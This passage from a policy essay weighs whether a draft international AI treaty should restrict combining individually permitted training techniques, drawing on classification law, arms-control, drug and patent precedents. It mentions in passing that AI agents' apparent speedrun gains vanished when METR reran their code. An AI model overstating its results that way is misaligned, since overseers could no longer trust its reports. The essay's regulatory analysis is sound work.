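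The order is also limited to information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone else produced for it. An authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Officials may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, and basic scientific research is exempt unless it clearly relates to national security. Two papers from private laboratories would normally fail the first of these conditions.

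Classification specialists disagree about whether compilations should be secret, even where the government controls the information. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on his 1992 article, Quist argues that mere compilations should stay unclassified because an adversary can assemble them too. He relies on what the Department of Energy's classifiers call the keystone principle, under which no one may divide classified information so finely that every piece is unclassified, so a classified whole must have at least one classified piece.

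Quist supports this by arguing that releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, so releasing any number of them also does zero damage. This is the weakest part of his case, because it assumes that the damage from a combination is just the sum of the damage from its parts. A regulator who tested A and B separately and approved both would be making the same assumption. His point about adversaries is much stronger, because if both papers are public, classifying a recipe that cites them does not prevent anyone else from writing it.

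He does accept classification where the compiler has added something of substance, such as an expert's choice of which data to trust. The third laboratory did this when it picked A and B out of the literature and measured 1.50×. That measurement is in neither paper, so a government could in principle keep it secret while leaving A and B public, but only until another laboratory tried the same pair.

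The cases show that compilations are hard to control. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation listed the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, noting that different people could each request one unit's ratings and assemble the list themselves. The appeals court reversed the order, largely out of deference to the Army's generals. By then the Army had changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units, as the keystone principle would have required from the start.

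Five years later, an appeals court accepted the Pentagon's compilation theory for a bulletin of technical abstracts, but sent the case back for findings on matters including how many of the entries were also in a catalogue at public libraries. In a 1978 case, a court let the government withhold even the unclassified titles of National Security Council studies, because the list was chronological and would have shown how the White House reacted to events. The court did not rule out a later request for the same titles in scrambled order.

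Quist also mentions a puzzle about missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, it is unclear how to classify the locations of 23 silos, or of 499. A numerical threshold at least settles that kind of question, and with the twenty small techniques it falls at the fourteenth.

Secrecy rules work to the extent that the government holds the parts and trained officials judge each case, though those officials often make mistakes. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports an August 2026 Air Force notice that describes high error rates and frequent overclassification, with hundreds of officials making decisions and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Training techniques are mostly privately held or already published, so a regulator of combinations of techniques would have to make similarly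 difficult judgments without controlling the techniques themselves.

### Precedents in the MIRI draft

The draft relies on a stricter kind of secrecy for its research restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts data on atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material from the moment the data exist, unless the government decides that publication is safe. This "born secret" doctrine applies to private researchers as well as officials. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it is constitutional.

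In 1979, the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked out the design from unclassified sources, so the dispute was partly about whether the government could restrict a compilation of unclassified information. A judge blocked the article, but others published similar material and the government dropped the case. Born-secret rules could in theory cover an untried combination of A and B, but the case suggests that they fail once the parts are in print and enough people are interested.

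Scher and colleagues take their precedent for numerical limits from arms control. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union at 150 kilotons. The cap applied to the whole device, so designers could combine any improvements they liked as long as the explosion stayed under it, and seismologists could estimate the explosion's size from another country. A limit on a recipe's total CEG has the same form, but an inspector cannot measure CEG from a distance. Measuring it requires a second run with the baseline recipe for comparison.

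START, the 1991 treaty on strategic missiles, is a closer model for inspection. It required each side to share almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to report all the training code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve it in writing. The inspectors would therefore see the complete training recipe, whereas secrecy officials usually cannot see everything an adversary compiles from public facts.

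The draft's other nuclear and chemical precedents concern parts that are hard to make and have few innocent uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the supply of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissionable material, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must control transfers of listed precursors, and they have declared 97 weapons production facilities, most of which have since been verifiably destroyed. Optimizers and data filters are different because people use them in all kinds of machine learning, including the medical and industrial work that Article VIII encourages.

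Scher and colleagues cite such precedents only as evidence that governments can put a measure in place. They argue separately that the measure would be effective.

### Drugs whose ingredients must each contribute

When a company puts two drugs in one pill, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies regulation 21 CFR 300.50. Each component must contribute to the claimed effects, and the dose of each must make the combination safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need both.

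The rule grew out of a review of medicines already on the market, including Panalba, Upjohn's combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. Expert panels found no good evidence that patients benefited from taking the two together, and the FDA moved to withdraw the drug. Upjohn cited its wide use by doctors, but in 1970 a federal appeals court held that commercial success was not substantial evidence that a drug works.

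To show that each ingredient contributes, a company typically runs a factorial trial with four groups of patients, who receive both drugs, the first alone, the second alone, or a placebo. The makers of a migraine tablet that joins sumatriptan with the painkiller naproxen ran trials of this kind. The combination has to beat each drug alone:

effect(AB) > effect(A) and effect(AB) > effect(B)

This is a much weaker requirement than synergy. The two overlapping data filters would pass, since 1.12× is more than 1.10×, and A and B would pass easily.

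Trials become larger when they test several doses. Three doses of one drug and two of the other, plus a zero dose of each, make 4 × 3 = 12 groups. For a pill with three drugs, a company can run a leave-one-out test, which compares the full combination with each of the three pairs. This requires four groups instead of the eight in a full factorial.

The regulation also covers ingredients that do little alone. A component may be added to make the main drug safer or more effective, or to discourage abuse. Clavulanic acid, for example, kills few bacteria itself, but it disables an enzyme that some bacteria use to destroy the antibiotic amoxicillin.

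The rule is practical because the pill is a visible product with its ingredients on the label, it usually contains only two or three active drugs, and the company must pay for the tests before it can sell anything. A developer could likewise test a recipe before a large run, and the law could require the developer to pay. Training runs have an advantage over drug trials because no patient in a comparison group has to go without treatment. But a modern recipe contains dozens of techniques, each with settings to tune, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

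Compulsory testing would also create a problem that drug regulators do not have. A drug trial that shows a combination to be useless or harmful protects future patients, but a developer whose training experiment shows a forbidden gain of 1.50× also learns how to get it. The tests would therefore produce the knowledge that a research restriction is meant to hold back, unless the developer had to do them under supervision and keep the results confidential.

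The regulation applies only to drugs combined in a single dosage form, so a doctor who prescribes two approved pills to the same patient does not need a factorial trial first. The FDA leaves most combinations of separate drugs to professional judgment.

### Patents on known elements

Under patent law, a combination of existing parts can't be patented if it was obvious. The leading American case is *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). Adjustable accelerator pedals already existed, and so did electronic sensors that signal the pedal's position to the engine. Teleflex claimed patent rights over an adjustable pedal with a sensor attached at a fixed pivot point, and sued KSR for making something similar. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the claim was invalid, because a pedal designer of ordinary skill would have seen the benefit of combining the two.

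The lower court had looked in earlier documents for a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the parts. The Supreme Court found this too rigid and held that a combination of familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious if it yields only predictable results.

The Court discussed two older cases with opposite outcomes. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), it had upheld a patent on a battery that was made from known materials but worked far better than experts expected. In *Anderson's-Black Rock* (1969), it had rejected a patent on a road-paving machine with a heater mounted on it, because the heater and the paver each did only what they would have done separately. Synergy is thus evidence of invention, though the Court did not require it for every patent.

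Patent law compares a combination's result with what a skilled person would have predicted, which need not be the product of the separate gains. If the literature already explained why A helps B, a good researcher might have expected 1.50×, and the combination would be synergistic but obvious. Kim and colleagues' pairing of larger models with stronger weight decay may be an example for anyone who starts now, since their paper is public. Because publications change what is obvious, patent law applies the test as of a fixed date, normally the date of the application. A regulator could do the same when deciding what the researchers who published B should have foreseen.

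*KSR* offers one guide to how much foresight is reasonable to expect. The Court held that a combination may be obvious if it was "obvious to try", meaning that designers had a finite number of identified, predictable solutions to a known problem. A hundred published techniques make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Those numbers are finite but large, so an untested pair would usually be obvious to try only if designers had a specific reason to choose it, such as a known bottleneck that one technique creates and the other removes.

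Patent examiners and courts can apply the test because the applicant describes the combination in writing and wants it to look surprising, while competitors have reason to argue that it was not. Under a research restriction, these incentives would be reversed. A laboratory with a 1.50× recipe would gain nothing by announcing that the result was surprising, and might keep the recipe as a trade secret. Trade-secret law protects a unique combination of publicly known components if it gives its owner a competitive advantage, and doesn't require the owner to show it to an examiner.

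## Should combining permitted techniques be restricted

The third laboratory in the running example used only permitted techniques, yet its recipe reached a gain of 1.50×. Under the MIRI draft, what it may do next depends mainly on the size of its planned training run, because Article IV puts runs above 10²² FLOP under supervision and does not restrict smaller ones.

### What inspectors check under Article IV

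The treaty's technical body keeps an AI Technique Whitelist, and a supervised run may use only the techniques on it. Inspectors at the site read the training code to confirm this. The run also needs their written approval, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors may withhold it or demand changes.

If A and B are both on the list, a recipe that combines them passes the check of its individual techniques. An inspector who suspected a strong joint effect could still refuse approval, but Article IV doesn't require inspectors to look for one and sets no limit on a recipe's total gain. The technical body can also request copies of the model during training and pause the run if they show worrisome capabilities, but by then the developer would probably know that the combination works.

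Scher and colleagues intend the list partly to expose secret research. If an unfamiliar method appears in a supervised run, someone must have done research to find it. Scher describes a similar review of training code, which would stop covert laboratories from using monitored chips to scale up their discoveries. That review lets through any method that was already known. This makes sense for catching secret laboratories, but the review could also let through a recipe made of A and B, since the recipe contains nothing unfamiliar.

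Article VIII's limits on research apply at any scale, including to runs below 10²² FLOP, which the whitelist doesn't cover. Whether they cover a small experiment with A and B depends on how one reads "significantly" and "dramatically" in the draft, and a gain of 1.50× could be argued either way. Another version of *Article VIII*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against building superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such qualifiers. It restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency, so even a combined gain of 1.01× would count.

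### The case for restricting combinations

The argument for restriction rests on three premises:

1. The rules exist to limit how capable a model can become at a fixed amount of compute.
2. Techniques that are each under the gain threshold can exceed it together.
3. A list of permitted techniques cannot show which combinations will do so.

The draft's notes on Article VIII support the premise about purpose. They explain that some research must stop to keep capabilities from advancing even when training compute stays constant. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a saving comes from a new optimizer or from a new combination of two old techniques.

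A single gain of 1.50×, like the one from combining A and B, may be too small to matter. It is worth about five months of historical progress, and the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could absorb it, because Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous, partly to leave room for better algorithms. But the cap could not absorb many such gains. Three independent gains of 1.50× multiply to about 3.4×, which is enough to train a model equal to DeepSeek-V3 within the cap. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. The premise is therefore much stronger for gains that accumulate than for any single one.

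The premise that permitted techniques can cross the threshold together doesn't depend on synergy. Twenty independent techniques worth 1.02× each multiply to 1.49×, which is enough to cross it. Strong synergy may be rare, since much of the synergy in published experiments shrinks after proper tuning, and the grid of seven models and seven datasets showed mostly independent effects on benchmark scores. Where synergy does occur, it makes the total harder to predict.

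Could a regulator choose the list so carefully that no combination matters? One way is to demand a very small gain from each technique. For 36 independent techniques to stay under 1.30× together, each could be worth at most

1.30^(1/36) ≈ 1.007×

No realistic ablation can measure a gain that small, and the calculation assumes that there is no synergy.

A better way is to use the best recipe known when the treaty begins as the baseline and list only the techniques it contains. Using the whole list then gives a gain of exactly 1.00×. This is the most serious objection to restricting combinations, because companies have already had strong commercial reasons to look for good ones, and the baseline includes whatever they found. The only remaining gain is from combinations that nobody has tried, including versions of the recipe that leave something out. This method also assumes that the regulator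 knows the best recipe, which may be a company's secret.

### How many combinations there are

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in the two families. This is a realistic number of techniques to start from. Nine of them needed almost no compute to develop. Most innovations of this kind do the same calculation faster, so they don't change what a model learns and are unlikely to be synergistic in that respect. The table shows the count with and without these nine, and the effect of adding one more technique to the full list.

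| Techniques | Pairs | Triples | All possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 351 | 2,925 | about 134 million |
| 36 | 630 | 7,140 | about 69 billion |
| 37 | 666 | 7,770 | about 137 billion |

Many of these sets are not usable recipes, since some techniques are probably alternatives to one another. But the catalogue also omits everything developers do after pre-training or have kept secret. Either way, nobody can test all the sets, and each technique added to the list doubles the number of sets.

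Testing all pairs is much more manageable, requiring 667 recipes, including the baseline and the 36 single techniques. If each run uses 10¹⁹ FLOP, as the largest runs in the grid of models and datasets do, the total is 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, can perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, testing every recipe would take about five days, or five weeks with seven tuning runs per recipe. Testing triples as well would take eight weeks without any tuning.

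At a larger scale of 10²² FLOP per recipe, testing the pairs on the same chips would take about 13 years. A regulator can look for synergy among pairs in small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones, but anyone else with half a million dollars' worth of chips can do the same.

### What happened when AI agents did the searching

In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran a two-week trial in which two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, searched for ways to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a fixed model and dataset, and could change only the optimizer, the model's initial parameter values and settings such as the learning rate. The best of their about 10,000 runs took 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry, which took 2,990.

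In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents could not improve on the baseline. They made progress by tuning and by stacking methods that human contestants had already published, which a whitelist does not restrict. They also needed new human records to keep improving, so a treaty that stopped people from publishing new techniques would probably slow this kind of search too.

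The search used about 14,000 hours of H200 chips, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. Sixteen of them would have finished in a little over five weeks. The average run lasted 1.4 chip-hours, which at the chip's full rated speed is at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one two-thousandth of the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. The whole search probably exceeded that threshold, which could matter legally because Article II includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" in its definition of a training run. If a search through combinations counts as one run, this one would have needed approval. The draft doesn't specify how to add up the compute used in such a search, and a developer could try to avoid the rule by splitting the search into several projects.

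The 2% improvement is small for 10,000 runs, but people had already worked intensively on the contest. The trial probably understates what agents can do. Prime Intellect calls it a lower bound and reports that the agents often tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, stopped runs too early and had a poor grasp of how components interact. Agents with these habits will miss a partner technique that does harm at first. But counting steps can also overstate the gain, since a more elaborate optimizer can need more compute per step.

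METR has estimated the cost of a similar search on the main speedrun, where the goal is to reduce training time. In July 2026 it estimated that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If that cost stayed constant, 26 such improvements would give a 1.30× speedup for about $65,000. METR also gave AI agents budgets of more than $10,000 each. The apparent progress of older models such as GPT-5 disappeared when METR reran their final code, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest gains. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so the cost of searching depends more on chips than on the agents.

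These figures come from a tiny model, and nobody knows how much of such a gain would remain in a run at 10²⁴ FLOP. But they do suggest that small groups can afford to search for combinations.

### The case against restricting combinations

Opponents of restriction can argue that every training recipe combines techniques, even one that a hospital's research group uses to train a small model to read X-rays. Requiring permission for each new combination would therefore restrict almost all machine learning.

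This is a good argument against a rule for small runs. It is much weaker above 10²² FLOP, where every run already needs approval, so checking the whole recipe would add work to that process rather than require a new one. Article IV also lets the technical body make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Another argument is that nobody knows a joint gain before measuring it. Scher makes a similar point about requiring researchers to register their plans in advance, saying that it is inherently difficult to predict what a piece of research will lead to. A developer could break a rule against strong combinations with no way of knowing beforehand. In the factorial example, nothing indicates the 1.80× gain from X, Y and Z until all three are present. As with the researchers who published A, it is fairest to regulate what a developer does after someone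 has measured the gain. The law could allow the first small experiment but forbid the developer to scale up or share a recipe that turned out to exceed the threshold.

The hardest argument to answer is that the test is itself the research. As with compulsory testing modelled on drug trials, whoever measures 1.50× also learns how to get it. Moving the test to the regulator's own facility helps, but even a refusal without explanation reveals information. Suppose two of the 630 pairs are over the threshold. A secret laboratory might have to test hundreds of pairs to find them, but it could go straight to those two if it learned which recipes the regulator had refused.

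A regulator can limit this leak by keeping decisions confidential, capping the number of recipes a developer may submit and sometimes asking for changes without giving a reason, but these measures can't stop it entirely. A list of refusals is valuable to a secret laboratory that lacks ideas, but much less useful to one that lacks chips, because a large run with A and B would still need a monitored facility. Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem for verification, which suggests that the leak would be most dangerous where the compute limits had already failed.

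### Five possible rules

Restriction is easier to justify for large training runs than for small ones, so the form of the rule matters a great deal. The table compares five rules, assuming that techniques A and B are each permitted separately. For rules that require measurement, the regulator also needs a set of baseline runs, which it can reuse.

| Rule | A and B together | What it misses | What it wrongly stops | Runs needed to check |
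|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free combination of listed techniques | Allowed | Every joint gain | No combination | None |
| List of whole recipes | Stopped until tested, then refused | Gains from settings the list leaves open | Every harmless recipe not yet tested | 1 per recipe, or 7 with tuning |
| Cap on a run's total gain | Stopped | Gains that appear only in larger runs | Some recipes just under 1.30× | 1 per recipe, or 7 with tuning |
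| List of named combinations | Stopped once someone has measured 1.50× | Untested combinations and slow accumulation | Recipes in which another technique cancels the gain | 667 for all pairs of 36 |
| Notification | Allowed, but the regulator knows | Whatever developers fail to report | Nothing | None |

Article IV allows **free combination** if inspectors approve every recipe whose parts are all on the list. This rule is the easiest to enforce because inspectors only have to read code. Scher suggests that an AI system could do most of this reading and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets, provided inspectors could trust the system and confirm that it had reviewed all the code. The rule works reasonably well if the baseline already includes the best known recipe. If it doesn't, developers can combine listed techniques until their total gain is far above the threshold.

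**A list of whole recipes** forbids every combination until the regulator has tested it. This would stop A and B, and it would also stop X, Y and Z even if no one suspected them. But it would block harmless work too. If the regulator has tested 30 of the 630 pairs and five of the remaining 600 are over the threshold, the rule blocks 595 harmless pairs along with those five.

It also needs a definition of "the same recipe", because changing the weight decay alone can turn an approved recipe into a much better one. Article IV partly addresses this problem for supervised runs, where the technical body approves, before the run starts, a set of small modifications that the developer may make during training. An approved recipe could likewise come with a range for each setting, and the regulator would have to test the recipe at the best settings within those ranges.

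**A cap on a run's total gain** directly limits the quantity that the threshold concerns. It rules out combining A and B (1.50×) or the twenty small techniques (1.49×), but allows the two overlapping data filters (1.12×). Checking compliance requires an ordinary measurement of the recipe's CEG. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a test at 10²² FLOP uses 1% of the run's compute, or 7% with seven tuning runs.

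Errors are unavoidable near the 1.30× threshold. If the measured gain has a random error of 2%, a recipe worth 1.28× will appear to exceed the threshold about one time in five, and one worth 1.32× will appear to fall below it about as often. Repeating the measurement when the result is close would reduce both errors. Deliberate understatement is a bigger worry, since a developer could submit a badly tuned recipe, get approval at 1.25× and tune it properly afterwards. The regulator would therefore have to do the tuning itself or restrict the developer to the tested settings.

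The main weakness of this rule is that a test at one hundredth of the size can miss a gain that grows with compute. Inspectors could catch some of these gains during the run by comparing copies of the model with what the baseline would have achieved at the same point, but a recipe such as strong weight decay shows its benefit only near the end.

A milder version would adjust the amount of compute and let the run go ahead. If C is the compute a developer wants to use and G the gain of the recipe, the rule would be

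C × G ≤ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The laboratory with A and B could then train with up to about 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and its model would be no better than one from a permitted recipe with a gain of 1.30× at the full 10²⁴. This removes the sharp difference in treatment between gains of 1.29× and 1.31×, so developers have less reason to dispute small measurement errors. It also fits the treaty's stated purpose better than a refusal, because it limits the resulting model. Article IV already allows inspectors to require modifications, which could include a smaller run.

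**A list of named combinations** would restrict only the pairs or groups of techniques that someone has found to be too strong. Under Article III, the head of the technical body may change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay poses a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it for longer. A report of 1.50× from A and B could therefore lead to a ban within days. The list would not cover combinations that nobody has reported, and it would miss the twenty small techniques because no pair among them stands out.

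Publishing the list would also tell everyone which combinations are worth trying, but if the list were secret, developers could break the rule without knowing it. A developer might avoid a published restriction by replacing B with a closely related technique, so the regulator would have to name families of techniques and decide where each family ends. The regulator would also need to run 37 more tests for every technique added to the 36 to keep the list complete for pairs.

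**Notification** requires developers to tell the regulator what they combine and what gain they measure. It adds little for runs above 10²² FLOP, because Article IV already requires all the training code and data. It is more useful for smaller experiments, where researchers are likely to discover the joint gain of A and B first. But the regulator is also least likely to catch unreported experiments at that scale. According to Scher, no known method can reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s. Compliance would depend on researchers' willingness to report, on whistleblowers and on the penalties for hiding a result.

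The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed a much more open form of disclosure. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to a summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the proposal includes "total research transparency", under which frontier training centres would publish their architectures and training methods to speed up safety research and let outsiders see their work. Unlike a confidential report under a gain threshold, publication would reveal the 1.50× recipe to every laboratory with enough chips at once.

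The cap on total gain is the best of the five rules for supervised runs. Inspectors already have the code, the data and the power to refuse a run, and a measured limit would give them a definite basis for refusing. Without one, American and Chinese inspectors could block each other's runs by claiming to suspect a combination. The whitelist is still useful as an easy first check and for exposing secret research. Below 10²² FLOP, none of the rules that forbid combinations can be enforced without an intolerable burden, so the remaining option is confidential notification, ideally with protection for people who report a strong result they found by accident.

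### Whether limits on research work without limits on compute

All five rules assume that restricting research is worthwhile. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to doubt this. It builds on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most past progress came from algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. By its account, their estimates imply a total efficiency gain of about 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but only 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the smaller gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

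Forethought concludes that if governments cap compute, restrictions on research are less necessary than the usual figure of 3× a year suggests. It also concludes that restrictions are less likely to work if compute keeps growing, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. Even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, so a ban could hardly have kept the Transformer hidden for long.

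Barnett's findings seem to point the other way, since even limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and probably need legal measures alongside them.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 1% of the compute or 90%, and leaves the size of the gains to future work. Forethought considers their size and finds that most of the gains depend on large runs. A cap could therefore let researchers discover half of the techniques and still hold back most of the benefit. Barnett's figures also include only the compute reported in the papers that introduced each innovation, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale.

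If compute is firmly capped, a research restriction only has to address the gains that techniques can produce in small and medium runs. The 1.50× gain from A and B is one of these, as long as it doesn't depend on size. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 13 months, it would take a little over seven years for a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP to need only 10²², and longer if nothing like the Transformer appears again. A pause of two or three years could probably do without a rule on combinations, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need one.

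The rules become harder to apply if compute keeps growing. Forethought describes the AI Futures Project's plan as one in which the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while governments slow algorithmic progress. Regulators would then have to remeasure the gain from combining A and B at every new size, because a combination that was harmless at 10²⁶ might exceed the threshold at 10²⁸. Forethought also cites research in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but did harm at high compute, so a list of dangerous combinations could include some that are no longer dangerous and miss others that have become so.

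This evidence is mostly about pre-training. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning, which has recently produced some of the largest improvements, also depends on scale, but acknowledges that the evidence isn't conclusive. If strong combinations of reinforcement learning techniques work well in small runs, a compute cap will limit progress less than the pre-training evidence suggests.

A compute cap would also change what researchers work on. In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5× a year, and if that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Barnett thinks it plausible that strong caps would push researchers away from such experiments and towards innovations that need less compute. Recombining known techniques in small models is among the least compute-intensive kinds of research, so combinations could account for a larger share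 of progress under a cap than they do now, even if overall progress slowed.
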